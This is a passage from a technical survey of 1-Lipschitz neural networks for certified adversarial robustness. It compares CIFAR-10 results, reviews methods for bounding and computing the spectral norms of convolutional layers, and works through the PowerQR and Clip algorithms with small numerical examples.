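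The argument's weakness is that f depends on the distance to all of A and B, including images that nobody has collected. If f is built from training images alone, it becomes a nearest-neighbor classifier, which is poor at recognizing photographs from their pixels. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) cites a related objection, that adversarial training can increase the error on unaltered inputs when data are finite, even if a perfect classifier exists. Leino and colleagues also concede that training may not find the function in their theorem, and that the product bound may be too loose to certify it.

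### The choice of loss

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues argued in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022) that constraining the Lipschitz constant does not in itself reduce clean accuracy. Dividing the scores of any network with a finite Lipschitz constant by that constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predicted classes. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore comes from the loss used in training.

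The usual loss for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−m/t)), where m is the lead of the correct class and t is a setting called the temperature. In an unconstrained network, t hardly matters because training can enlarge the scores to compensate, which a 1-Lipschitz constraint prevents. For a lead of 0.2 and t = 1, the loss is 0.598, only slightly below the 0.693 of a tie, so training keeps widening the leads on images already classified correctly. With t = 0.01, the loss is practically zero, and training concentrates on the images that are still misclassified. Raising the temperature therefore favors large certified radii over clean accuracy. Brau and colleagues describe the same effect for the loss of Prach and Lampert, which combines a temperature with a required lead.

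The argument shows that accurate 1-Lipschitz classifiers exist, but dividing the scores doesn't change the certified radius, so it doesn't show that one network can have both high clean accuracy and large radii. The argument also assumes a constraint on the true Lipschitz constant, whereas training in practice constrains each layer.

### Smoothness and the number of weights

Bubeck and Sellke connected smoothness to network size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose a model with p weights fits n noisy training examples with d input values each, and fits them more closely than the noise level, so that it has partly memorized the noise. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

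√(nd / p).

With d-dimensional inputs, a model needs roughly n weights to fit n examples but roughly nd to fit them smoothly. The theorem assumes that the weights are not extremely large, that the model depends smoothly on them, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every Lipschitz function of a random input stays close to its average, as it does for Gaussian noise in many dimensions.

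CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with 25 million weights, the bound is √6.1, or about 2.5, which is above 1. This figure is only a rough guide, because the theorem leaves out constants, photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, and a classifier can be accurate on new images without memorizing noisy labels. The theorem also gives only a necessary size, so a network that large may still not be smooth.

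Ordinary networks usually fit their training data easily and lose accuracy on new data. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) suggests that for 1-Lipschitz networks, fitting the training data is the harder part. Too few weights, the wrong activation function and a loss that requires large margins could each produce this pattern.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2024

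Published results were hard to compare because the networks, losses and training times differed. Prach and colleagues therefore trained seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer in the same architecture, with the same loss and optimizer, for 24 hours on one graphics processor. They tried four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million weights, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination of layer and size. For each kind of layer, the table gives the size with the highest certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

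| Layer | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew exponential (SOC) | 25 million | 76.9% | 66.3% |
| CPL | 100 million | 76.8% | 65.2% |
| LOT | 6 million | 76.6% | 64.6% |
| SLL | 25 million | 75.3% | 62.8% |
| AOL | 100 million | 73.7% | 61.5% |
| BCOP | about 100 million or fewer | 74.6% | 61.5% |
| Cayley | 6 million | 74.2% | 61.1% |

(LOT makes a matrix V orthogonal by computing V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) at each frequency, and BCOP assembles a kernel from several small orthogonal matrices.)

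The layers differed by only about five points, and exact orthogonality doesn't explain their ranking, since CPL beat three of the four orthogonal layers. Prach and colleagues found that layers with a built-in residual connection generally did better. They saw no sign of vanishing gradients in the layers without exact orthogonality. The largest networks were often no better than the medium ones, but they also completed fewer passes through the data in the same training time, so it's unclear whether more weights would help.

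Even the best network was far less accurate than ordinary ones. The wide residual network that Cisse and colleagues trained conventionally in 2017 had a clean accuracy of 95.63 percent, almost 19 points higher. The Lipschitz constraint does not account for the whole gap, because the constrained networks also lacked batch normalization and separate skip connections.

The best published results came from longer training and often from larger networks. The technical appendix lists these results, including certified accuracy at larger radii.

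| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL XL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3% | 65.8% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| SOC LipNet-15 | 21 million | 79.4% | 67.0% | 52.6% | 38.3% |
| Cholesky LiResNet, with generated images | 49 million | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 53.5% |

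CPL XL and AOL Large have nearly equal certified accuracy at radius 36/255, but AOL Large is 7 points worse on unaltered images and 16 points better at 108/255. Béthune and colleagues predicted that the loss would produce this tradeoff, although the two networks also use different layers. Comparing two methods at a single radius can therefore miss most of the difference between them.

The last network in the table is better than the others at every radius and on clean images, with far fewer weights than the largest ones. Its training set included extra images generated by a diffusion model. Much of the apparent trade-off in the earlier results was therefore not inherent to 1-Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues have since reported higher figures with larger 1-Lipschitz networks. More data has diminishing returns, however. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each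 doubling of the training set added about 5 percent to certified accuracy.

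## Faster estimates and guaranteed upper bounds, 2021 to 2026

A robustness certificate is valid only if none of the layer norms it uses is underestimated, and training needs new estimates of these norms every few updates. The two main methods available by 2020 each met only one of these needs. The power method is fast, but it approaches the norm from below. The Fourier method of Sedghi and colleagues is exact for circular padding, but slow. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) reports that it took 185 seconds for the convolutions of a ResNet-18, against 0.7 seconds for 100 rounds of the power method. Since 2020, several groups have looked for estimates that are fast to compute and provably not too low.

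### Bounds from the kernel alone

The cheapest bounds use only the kernel weights, so their cost doesn't depend on the image size. A kernel for images is an array with four indices: output channel, input channel, height and width. Yoshida and Miyato flattened it into a matrix with one row per output channel. In 2021, Singla and Feizi considered four such flattenings, or unfoldings, and took the smallest of their norms. As Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, state the result, a layer with kernels of height h and width w satisfies

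σ₁(layer) ≤ √(hw) · min( σ₁(R₁), σ₁(R₂), σ₁(R₃), σ₁(R₄) ).

| Unfolding | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | output channel and height | input channel and width |
| R₂ | output channel and width | input channel and height |
| R₃ | output channel | input channel, height and width |
| R₄ | input channel | output channel, height and width |

R₃ alone gives the bound from Parseval networks, and the other matrices can give much lower bounds. For example, suppose a single-channel 3 × 3 kernel has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. R₃ is then a row with three ones, so its norm is √3 and its bound is 3√3 ≈ 5.20. R₁ is the kernel itself, an identity matrix with norm 1, so its bound is 3. With circular padding, the layer triples a constant image, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 3.

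Grishina and colleagues replace the four norms with a single number that is never larger than any of them. The tensor norm ‖K‖ of a kernel is the largest absolute value of

Σ K[a, b, p, q] · x_a · y_b · s_p · t_q

over all complex vectors x, y, s and t of length 1. They prove that

‖K‖ ≤ σ₁(layer) ≤ √(hw) · ‖K‖.

The upper bound follows from the Fourier matrices of the layer. At a given frequency, the matrix is a sum over kernel positions (p, q), each multiplied by a wave. The wave is the product of a vertical factor with h entries and a horizontal factor with w entries, all of absolute value 1, so the factors have lengths √h and √w. Dividing by these lengths puts √(hw) in front of an expression like the one above, which can't exceed ‖K‖. The bound can be too high because it allows any vectors s and t, not only waves. An unfolding allows even more, since it merges two or three of the vectors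 into one longer vector that need not be their product. The √(hw)‖K‖ bound also covers zero padding, because a zero-padded layer's norm never exceeds the largest norm over all possible frequencies, including those that don't fit the image.

On random 3 × 3 kernels with 64 to 512 channels, the unfolding bound was 65 to 73 percent too high and the tensor-norm bound 1 to 4 percent. With 7 × 7 kernels, the unfolding bound was about 2.6 times the true norm, and the tensor-norm bound was at most 13 percent too high. The tensor-norm bound has a smaller advantage on trained weights. In the thirteen 3 × 3 layers with stride 1 of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the unfolding bound was 12 to 56 percent too high and the tensor-norm bound 1 to 43 percent. Over all thirteen layers, the errors multiply to a factor of about 29 for the unfolding bound and 6 for the tensor-norm bound.

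Grishina and colleagues find the tensor norm with a version of the power method that updates each of the four vectors in turn, choosing the best one given the other three. One cycle through all four takes a few operations per kernel weight. They run one cycle per training update, which lengthened an epoch (one pass through the training data) from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

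This search approaches the maximum from below and can stop at a lower local maximum, so they recommend several random starts when no good starting vectors are available. The theorem guarantees an upper bound only when the true maximum is used. The unfolding bound has the same limitation if its norms are estimated with the power method. In the tests of Delattre and colleagues, it gave 2.03 for a layer with a norm of 2.05. That layer had 1 × 1 kernels, for which √(hw) is 1, so the bound had no margin to offset the error.

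Grishina and colleagues list their bound as valid for any padding, but their proof covers only zero and circular padding, and the bound can fail for reflection padding. Reflection padding fills each position beyond the edge with the value the same distance on the other side of the edge position, so the first output for the kernel (1, 1, 1) is x₁ + 2x₂. On four positions, the layer turns (1, 2, 2, 1), which has length √10, into (5, 5, 5, 5), which has length 10. The layer's norm is therefore at least 3.16, which exceeds the bound of √3 × √3 = 3.

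### Larger strides

In 2022, Senderovich and colleagues extended the exact Fourier method to any stride by treating a layer with stride s as a layer with stride 1 and s² times as many input channels.

The stride-2 layer from the first example has outputs 2x₁ + x₂ + x₄ and x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄. If x₁ and x₃ form one channel and x₂ and x₄ form another, the layer doubles the first channel and adds both entries of the second to each output. This is a circular convolution with stride 1 on signals of length 2. Its Fourier matrices are (2, 2) and (2, 0), and their norms, √8 and 2, are the layer's singular values.

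According to Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, the 2022 method can also save time and memory by restricting kernels to a compressed form, but the layer can then represent fewer maps.

Grishina and colleagues use the same rearrangement for their bound. It reduces the kernels' height and width, so the factor √(hw) drops from 7 to 4 for a 7 × 7 kernel with stride 2. In the small example, the tensor-norm bound falls from 4.24 to 3.24, while the true norm is 2.83.

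### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues found an iteration that approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), so it is never below σ₁, but it can be far above it. The matrix MᵀM, called the Gram matrix of M, has singular values σ₁², σ₂² and so on. The square root of its Frobenius norm is therefore (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)^(1/4), which is closer to σ₁ because the fourth powers give the largest value more weight. Taking the Gram matrix of the result squares the singular values again. After t such products the bound is

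b = (σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(t+1).

It is at least σ₁ at every step, and with m nonzero singular values it is at most m^(1/p) · σ₁.

For the kernel (1, 2, 1) on a zero-padded signal of length 4, M is small enough to do this by hand. M has four entries of 2 and six of 1, so its Frobenius norm is √22. The squared entries of MᵀM add up to 222, and those of the next Gram matrix add up to 31,582.

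| Products | First column of the matrix | Gram iteration | Power method from (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4.690 | 2.236 |
| 1 | (5, 4, 1, 0) | 3.860 | 3.196 |
| 2 | (42, 48, 27, 8) | 3.651 | 3.472 |
| 3 | (4861, 7056, 6069, 3264) | 3.619 | 3.605 |
| Limit | | 3.618 | 3.618 |

After each product, every column of the result is the vector that the power method reaches from one of the four unit signals. The third product covers the third and fourth rounds of the power method, and a fourth product would cover the next four rounds. The two estimates also bound σ₁ from below and above, so after three products it must lie between 3.605 and 3.619.

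The number of correct digits roughly doubles with each product, unless the largest singular values are equal, in which case the error only halves. Convergence is slowest for orthogonal matrices. For a 64 × 64 orthogonal matrix, the bound is still 6.7 percent too high after five products. Layers that training has clipped or pushed toward orthogonality therefore need more products.

On random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices, ten products took 1.8 milliseconds and overestimated the largest singular value by 0.0007 percent. The power method took 10 milliseconds for 100 rounds, and its estimate was still 0.14 percent too low. The entries grow quickly, so the software divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each product and restores the scale at the end.

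Gram iteration also avoids the problem with gradients when singular values tie. The gradient of b is the sum of uᵢvᵢᵀ over all singular directions, each weighted by (σᵢ/b)^(p−1). If two singular values tie for the largest, a training step lowers both, whereas the power method finds only one direction.

However, the method needs the matrix itself. For a circular convolution, Delattre and colleagues apply it to the small Fourier matrices in parallel and take the largest result. On the ResNet-18, this took 0.04 seconds instead of 185, and the norms were within 0.01 of the exact circular ones.

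### Multiplying kernels instead of matrices

The Fourier matrices cannot be used with zero padding, so Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, compute the products on the kernels instead. Away from the edges, MᵀM is another convolution, and almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) already use the sum of the absolute values in the kernel of MᵀM as a bound on σ₁². For the kernel (1, 1, −2), that sum is 12, so AOL divides the kernel by √12, or 3.464. Gram iteration then multiplies each new kernel by shifted copies of itself. Two more products lower the bound on σ₁ to 3.337 and then 3.266, and the limit is 3.182.

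That limit is the norm on an infinitely long signal. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), every step gives 4, while the norm of the zero-padded layer on four positions is 3.618. The theorem in the 2024 paper proves convergence to the true norm for Gram matrices computed from the layer's own matrix, but the kernel formula only gives upper bounds for those matrices. Its advantage is that a single calculation covers every image size. The method uses a lot of memory because the kernel nearly doubles in width with each product. A 3 × 3 kernel grows to 129 × 129 after six products.

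Delattre and colleagues also replaced the AOL divisors with tighter ones from later products. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141 by less than one point, from 62.8 to 63.5 percent for the smaller of two networks.

### How far the circular norm misses

Gram iteration on Fourier matrices is a guaranteed upper bound only for circular padding, and most networks use zero padding. For a kernel with positive weights, the circular norm is too high. On a long signal, the relative gap is roughly

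½ · (mean squared distance of the weights from the center) · (π/n)²,

where n is the signal length. For (1, 2, 1) the mean squared distance is 0.5, and for seven equal weights it is 4, so the wider kernel has about eight times the gap. This fits the measurements of Delattre and colleagues, in which the gap grew with kernel size and shrank with image size. With 3 × 3 kernels, it stayed small for all the numbers of channels they tried.

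The circular norm can also underestimate the zero-padded norm. The kernel (1, −2, 1) responds most to a signal that alternates in sign, but such a signal can't keep alternating when it wraps around an odd number of positions. For signals of length 5, the kernel's norm is 3.62 with circular padding and 3.73 with zero padding. The same thing happened in one layer of the trained ResNet-18, which had a circular norm of 4.39 and a zero-padded norm of 4.41, although the paper describes its bound as always above the zero-padded value.

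For a kernel of length 3, zero padding on n positions gives the same outputs as circular padding on n + 1 positions if the extra input is zero and the extra output is ignored. Neither restriction can raise the norm, so the circular norm at length n + 1 is an upper bound on the zero-padded norm. In general, the number of extra positions needed is half the kernel length, rounded down. The 2024 paper instead multiplies the circular bound by a correction factor, which is about 1.005 for a 3 × 3 kernel on a 224 × 224 image after four or five products.

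In the 2023 measurements, the circular and zero-padded norms of the ResNet-18 layers differed by at most 0.7 percent. Grishina and colleagues report lower norms for the last three layers with stride 1, which would make the circular values 8 to 10 percent too high. Different image sizes probably explain the disagreement. For 224 × 224 images, the last layers of a ResNet-18 receive 7 × 7 inputs. At that size, the circular norm of a 3 × 3 kernel that applies (1, 2, 1) in both directions is 8 percent too high.

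Such errors multiply through the network. The table compares product bounds for whole networks with the one from the power method on zero-padded layers.

| Network | Gram iteration, circular | Unfolding bound |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 times | 24 times |
| ResNet-18 | 1.47 times | 88 times |
| ResNet-152 | 1.92 times | 84,000 times |

VGG16 is a convolutional network without residual connections. Another fast bound from 2021, by Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues, was 30 billion times too high for the ResNet-18.

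Ignoring the stride causes a much larger error in the norm than using the wrong padding. The first layer of the ResNet-18 has a norm of 8.2 with its actual stride of 2, but 15.9 with a stride of 1. For the three 3 × 3 layers with stride 2, the stride-1 norm is 1.7 to 1.9 times the true one. The stride-1 norms are still valid upper bounds, because a larger stride only removes rows from the matrix. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues point out that Gram iteration, as published in 2023, has no version for larger strides, but its matrix products would also work on the wider Fourier matrices from the 2022 method.

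### Full spectra by local Fourier analysis

Faster ways to compute the whole spectrum are still useful for clipping. Sedghi and colleagues' method pads each kernel with zeros to the size of the image and then takes a fast Fourier transform. *LFA applied to CNNs* (van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) skips the padding. It uses local Fourier analysis, a tool for studying solvers of differential equations, to compute the small matrix for each frequency directly. Each matrix is a sum with one term per kernel position, so a 3 × 3 kernel needs nine terms, whatever the image size. With c channels and an n × n image, the running time falls from O(n²c²(c + log n)) to O(n²c³).

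The practical gain is modest because both methods spend most of their time decomposing the small matrices. With 16 channels, the time fell from 2.51 to 2.30 seconds for a 256 × 256 image, and from 181 to 125 minutes for a 16,384 × 16,384 image, which gives 4.3 billion singular values. Almost 90 percent of the saving on the larger image came from the decompositions, which ran faster because the new method stores the matrices in a more convenient order in memory.

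The results are exact only for circular padding. Van Betteray and colleagues compared them with true zero-padded spectra for images 4, 8 and 32 pixels wide. The difference was clear at the two smaller sizes and practically gone at 32 pixels.

### Upper bounds from three products

None of these upper bounds covers every padding and stride, but a random estimate can, because it only requires running the layer and its transpose. Let X be a random input whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. Its component along v₁ is also a standard normal number, ξ, so ‖MX‖ is at least σ₁|ξ|. With a safety factor θ, the estimate θ‖MX‖ is too low only if |ξ| is below 1/θ, which has probability at most 0.8/θ, so θ = 16 limits the risk to 5 percent.

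Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025), in *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm*, get by with a much smaller factor by combining two independent random inputs:

T = θ · √( (‖MᵀMX₁‖ / ‖MX₁‖)² + ‖MX₂‖² ).

The first term is a short run of the power method, which is accurate when one singular value dominates. The second is large when many singular values are similar in size, which is when the first may be too low. They prove that, for any nonzero matrix, T is too low with probability at most 10 percent for θ = 1.40, 5 percent for 1.76, 1 percent for 3.00 and 0.1 percent for 6.45. Automatic differentiation can supply the product with Mᵀ, so the guarantee holds for any implicitly linear layer.

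However, the bound is very loose for convolutions. For a convolution on a 28 × 28 image, scaled to a norm of 1, the estimate at a 5 percent risk was too high by 25.8 on average. The squared singular values of this layer add up to about 220, so ‖MX₂‖ alone is typically about 15, and multiplying by the safety factor θ raises it to 26. An older method that builds up information over successive products was tighter on this layer, but Naumov and colleagues found their own estimate better for matrices with one dominant singular value. Their estimate also works poorly in product bounds, because with 20 layers and a risk of 0.1 percent each, the safety factors alone multiply to more than 10¹⁶.

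### Layers whose norm is one of their weights

Another way to avoid the calculation is to store the layer in a form from which its norm can be read directly. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, train the Fourier coefficients of a circular convolution instead of its kernel. For real weights, about half of the coefficients determine the rest. The kernel (1, 2, 1) on a signal of length 4 is stored as the three numbers 4, 2 and 0, and the layer's norm is the largest absolute value among them. Clipping the norm to 3 means changing the 4 to a 3. The resulting kernel has four entries, as in the clipping example of Sedghi and colleagues, but this method does not need to cut it back to three.

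With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix of coefficients, so computing the norm again requires singular values. The layers also need circular padding, which can distort the output near the edges of an image. Margaryan and Hamelryck mainly use them as compact substitutes for dense layers. A dense layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs has about 4.2 million weights, whereas a circular convolution of the same size has 2,048.

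### The methods side by side

In the table, n is the image width, c the number of channels and k the kernel width. The computational complexities leave out constant factors.

| Method | Padding | Stride | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power method on the layer | any | any | lower estimate | n²c²k² per round |
| Fourier transform (2018) | circular | 1 | exact, full spectrum | n²c²(c + log n) |
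| Fourier transform with strides (2022) | circular | any | exact, full spectrum | similar, less with compressed kernels |
| Local Fourier analysis (2025) | circular | 1 | exact, full spectrum | n²c³ |
| Four unfoldings (2021) | circular, zero | any, but loose above 1 | upper bound if the four norms have converged | c²k² per round for 3 × 3 kernels and similar sizes |
| Tensor norm (2024) | circular, zero | any | upper bound if the search finds the maximum | c²k² per round |
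| Gram iteration on Fourier matrices (2023) | circular | 1 | upper bound, converges to the norm | n²c²(c + log n) |
| Gram iteration on kernels (2024) | circular, zero | 1 | upper bound, converges to the norm on an unlimited image | independent of n, but kernels nearly double in width per step |
| Random estimate (2025) | any | any | upper bound with a chosen probability | three passes through the layer or its transpose |
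| Circulant layers (2026) | circular | 1 | exact | one look at the weights, or n² small matrices with several channels |

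## Extracting and clipping singular values through gradients, 2024

Clipping a layer requires its largest singular values, the corresponding input directions, and a way to change the weights. The Fourier methods provide all three, but only for circular padding. Scaman and Virmaux's gradient method works for any padding and stride, but it finds one singular value at a time, and they didn't extend it to clipping. In 2024, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used gradients to both extract and clip singular values. Their PowerQR algorithm extracts several singular values at once, Clip lowers those above a target by adjusting the layer's weights, and FastClip runs both algorithms during training. These algorithms need only a function f(x) = Mx + b that software can differentiate.

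### PowerQR

PowerQR stores k vectors of length n as the columns of a matrix X:

```
repeat N times:
    X′ ← gradient of ½‖f(X) − f(0)‖²     (equals MᵀMX)
    X  ← X′ + μX
    decompose X into Q times R
    X  ← Q
singular values  ← √(diagonal of R − μ)
singular vectors ← columns of X
```

The gradient call is the same as in the power method, but applied to k vectors at once. The next line adds μ times the old vectors, where μ is a fixed shift that defaults to 1. Each round therefore multiplies X by MᵀM + μI, which has the same singular directions as MᵀM.

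The QR decomposition then makes the columns perpendicular again. It goes through them from left to right, removes from each column the parts that lie along earlier ones, and scales the rest to length 1. Without this step, every column would turn toward v₁. With it, the second column converges to v₂, the third to v₃, and so on. The diagonal of R contains the lengths before scaling, which converge to σᵢ² + μ, so subtracting μ and taking the square root gives σᵢ. (Standard QR software may return negative diagonal entries, in which case the formula needs their absolute values.)

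The table shows a run with k = 2 on the zero-padded kernel (1, 2, 1) and a signal of length 4, starting from (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0).

| Rounds | σ₁, μ = 0 | σ₁, μ = 1 | σ₂, μ = 0 | σ₂, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.546 | 2.506 | 1.939 | 1.944 |
| 2 | 3.280 | 3.220 | 2.641 | 2.505 |
| 3 | 3.504 | 3.471 | 2.684 | 2.669 |
| 4 | 3.584 | 3.568 | 2.641 | 2.648 |
| Limit | 3.618 | 3.618 | 2.618 | 2.618 |

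As with the power method, the estimate of σ₁ is never too high, but the estimate of σ₂ can be, because the second column contains some of v₁ until the first column converges.

A standard refinement gives more accurate estimates from the same vectors. It computes the singular values of MQ, a matrix with only k columns, instead of reading the diagonal of R. In the example with μ = 0, this gives 3.615 and 2.590 after two rounds, both closer to the limits than PowerQR's values after three. The refinement finds the best combinations of all k columns, so the error in σ₁ depends on the gap between σ₁ and σ₃ rather than between σ₁ and σ₂.

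Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues timed 100 rounds of PowerQR against k separate runs of the power method on a layer with 3 × 3 kernels, 32 input and 32 output channels, and a 32 × 32 image. They report that PowerQR was much faster, even though the power method's timing left out a step it needs, which is to remove each singular value before searching for the next. Both methods apply MᵀM about equally often. PowerQR is faster because it makes 100 gradient calls on k vectors each, which a graphics processor handles in parallel, instead of 100 × k calls on one vector each.

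The paper gives the complexity of the QR step as O(n²k) and considers it larger than that of the gradient. However, orthogonalizing k vectors of length n takes only on the order of nk² multiplications. For the test layer, n is 32,768, so with k = 10 this is about 3 million, against roughly 190 million for the forward and backward passes. The gradient therefore accounts for most of the computation, and extracting a few more singular values adds little beyond the extra passes.

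### The effect of the shift

According to Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, the shift makes the method both more stable and faster than the ordinary power method. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), repeats this. The claim about speed is wrong for positive shifts. Each round multiplies the ratio of the v₂ component to the v₁ component by

(σ₂² + μ) / (σ₁² + μ),

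and adding the same positive number to the numerator and the denominator moves this fraction closer to 1. In the example, it rises from 0.524 to 0.557 at μ = 1, which is why the shifted estimates of σ₁ in the table lag behind the others.

The slowdown is greatest for layers with small norms, such as those of a network clipped to a norm of 1. If σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.9, each round multiplies the unwanted component by 0.81 without a shift and by 0.905 with μ = 1, so the component takes about seven rounds to halve instead of just over three.

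Positive shifts speed up the power method for some other matrices. If a matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, the plain iteration never converges, but adding 1 changes them to 2 and 0, and the iteration then converges. MᵀM doesn't have this problem because it has no negative eigenvalues. The best shift for finding σ₁ is negative, halfway between −σ₂² and −σₙ², where σₙ is the smallest singular value. In the example, this shift is −3.5 and reduces the factor to 0.350. Choosing it requires a rough idea of the spectrum, and a shift that is too negative makes the iteration converge to the wrong direction.

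The claim about stability is better supported. If M maps some inputs to zero, multiplying by MᵀM can make the columns of X linearly dependent, so the QR step has no usable direction for one of them. This happens for the circular (1, 2, 1) layer with k = 4, because the layer maps the alternating signal to zero. A positive shift keeps the columns independent.

### Clip on a dense layer

Clip takes a target c and repeats the following steps until the layer's norm is no longer above it:

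```
find σ₁ and v₁ with PowerQR, from a random vector
while σ₁ > c:
    W′ ← W
    repeat N times:
        D  ← gradient in W′ of ½‖f_W′(v₁) − f_W(c·v₁/σ₁)‖²
        W′ ← W′ − λD
    W ← W′
    find σ₁ and v₁ again, from a new random vector
```

W stands for the layer's weights and λ for the step size. The objective compares the new layer's output on v₁ with the old layer's output on the shortened input (c/σ₁)v₁. The old layer stretches v₁ by σ₁, so its output on the shortened input is cu₁ + b, which is what a clipped layer should give for v₁. The gradient steps change the new weights until the two outputs match. The bias b appears in both outputs and cancels.

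For a dense layer, W is the matrix M itself. The difference between the outputs at the first step is (σ₁ − c)u₁, and the derivative of M′v₁ with respect to the entries of M′ brings in v₁, so

D = (σ₁ − c) u₁v₁ᵀ.

M is the sum of the matrices σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. With λ = 1, subtracting D replaces σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ with cu₁v₁ᵀ and leaves the other terms unchanged, so one step clips the largest singular value to exactly c.

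Suppose the 4 × 4 matrix from the circular (1, 2, 1) example belongs to a dense layer and the target is c = 3. The matrix stretches the constant signal the most, so every entry of u₁ and v₁ is 1/2 and every entry of u₁v₁ᵀ is 1/4. Clip subtracts 1/4 from all 16 entries. The first row becomes (1.75, 0.75, −0.25, 0.75), and the singular values change from 4, 2, 2, 0 to 3, 2, 2, 0.

After each pass, PowerQR has to start from a new random vector, because the old v₁ is still a singular vector, now with singular value c, and an iteration that started there would stay there. Each pass lowers only one singular value, so a dense layer with a thousand values above the target needs a thousand passes.

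### Shared weights and the step size

In the convolution, each of the three kernel weights fills four entries of the matrix, and the remaining four entries are always zero. Automatic differentiation adds the gradients of the entries that share a weight. Each entry's gradient is 1/4, so each kernel weight's gradient is 1, and D = (1, 1, 1). A step with λ = 1 subtracts 1 from every weight, but the exact correction would subtract 1/4. The kernel becomes (0, 1, 0), and its matrix has four singular values of 1, far below the target of 3.

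Repeating the step doubles the distance from the target each time. The gradient now points the other way and is twice as large, so the kernel becomes (2, 3, 2), with norm 7. The extra steps of the inner loop help only if λ is small enough.

In general, D equals (σ₁ − c)g, where g is the gradient of the spectral norm with respect to the layer's weights. (With c = 0 this is the gradient of Yoshida and Miyato's penalty.) A step of size λ therefore changes the norm by about

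−λ (σ₁ − c) ‖g‖²,

and the step that removes the whole excess is λ = 1/‖g‖². For a dense layer, g is u₁v₁ᵀ, whose squared entries add up to 1, so λ = 1 is right. In the circular example g is (1, 1, 1), and the right step is 1/3.

A limit on ‖g‖² follows from the older bounds on kernels. Changing the kernel by a small array E changes the layer's norm by at most the norm of a layer with kernel E. For kernels of height h and width w with zero or circular padding, that norm is at most √(hw) times the length of E, so ‖g‖² is at most hw. For a 3 × 3 kernel this limit is 9, and it is reached, for example, when the kernel has one channel, all its weights are positive, and the padding is circular, which makes the right step 1/9.

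Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues noticed the problem in practice. They write that convolutional layers need a "slightly lower value" of λ for the algorithm to be stable, and that the inner loop then lets the singular value converge to c. By the calculation above, λ may need a much larger reduction.

A small enough step always makes progress, even though it doesn't clip exactly. The spectral norm is a convex function of the kernel, so g never points away from the kernels that meet the target. If K is the current kernel and K* is any kernel with norm at most c, then a step of size λ gives

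‖K_new − K*‖² ≤ ‖K − K*‖² − λ(2 − λ‖g‖²)(σ₁ − c)².

Each step with λ below 2/‖g‖² therefore brings the kernel closer to every kernel that meets the target. For 3 × 3 kernels, any fixed λ below 2/9 satisfies this bound. The squared excesses have a finite sum, so the norm converges to c or drops below it, for any stride and for zero or circular padding. It may approach c without reaching it, so the outer loop needs a small tolerance. The argument also depends on PowerQR finding v₁ accurately.

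Other researchers had already controlled convolutions through gradients on the kernel. Guo and Ye (2019), in *On Regularization of Convolutional Kernels in Neural Networks*, derived gradient descent for a penalty that keeps all the singular values of a convolution's matrix near 1. Guo (2021), in *Regularization for convolutional kernel tensors to avoid unstable gradient problem*, added penalties that lower the largest singular value, raise the smallest, or do both. Guo's reason was that projecting a layer onto a norm limit prevents large singular values but not very small ones. Clip also acts only on the large ones. Unlike these penalties, it targets a specific norm and computes all its derivatives by automatic differentiation, so it needs no separate derivation for each kind of padding.

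### The circular example with a target of 3

The table compares ways to reduce the norm of the circular (1, 2, 1) layer from 4 to 3. The last column is the length of the change in the kernel.

| Method | Kernel | Singular values | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact clipping | (0.75, 1.75, 0.75, −0.25) | 3, 2, 2, 0 | 0.50 |
| Clip, λ = 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.73 |
| Clip, λ = 1/4 | (0.75, 1.75, 0.75) | 3.25, 1.75, 1.75, 0.25 | 0.43 |
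| Clip, λ = 1/3 | (0.667, 1.667, 0.667) | 3, 1.667, 1.667, 0.333 | 0.58 |
| Rescaling | (0.75, 1.5, 0.75) | 3, 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.61 |

A gradient step of size 1/4 gives the same kernel as one round of clipping and cutting by Sedghi and colleagues' method. Each weight appears four times in the matrix, so averaging the exact correction over those four entries is the same as taking a quarter of the summed gradient.

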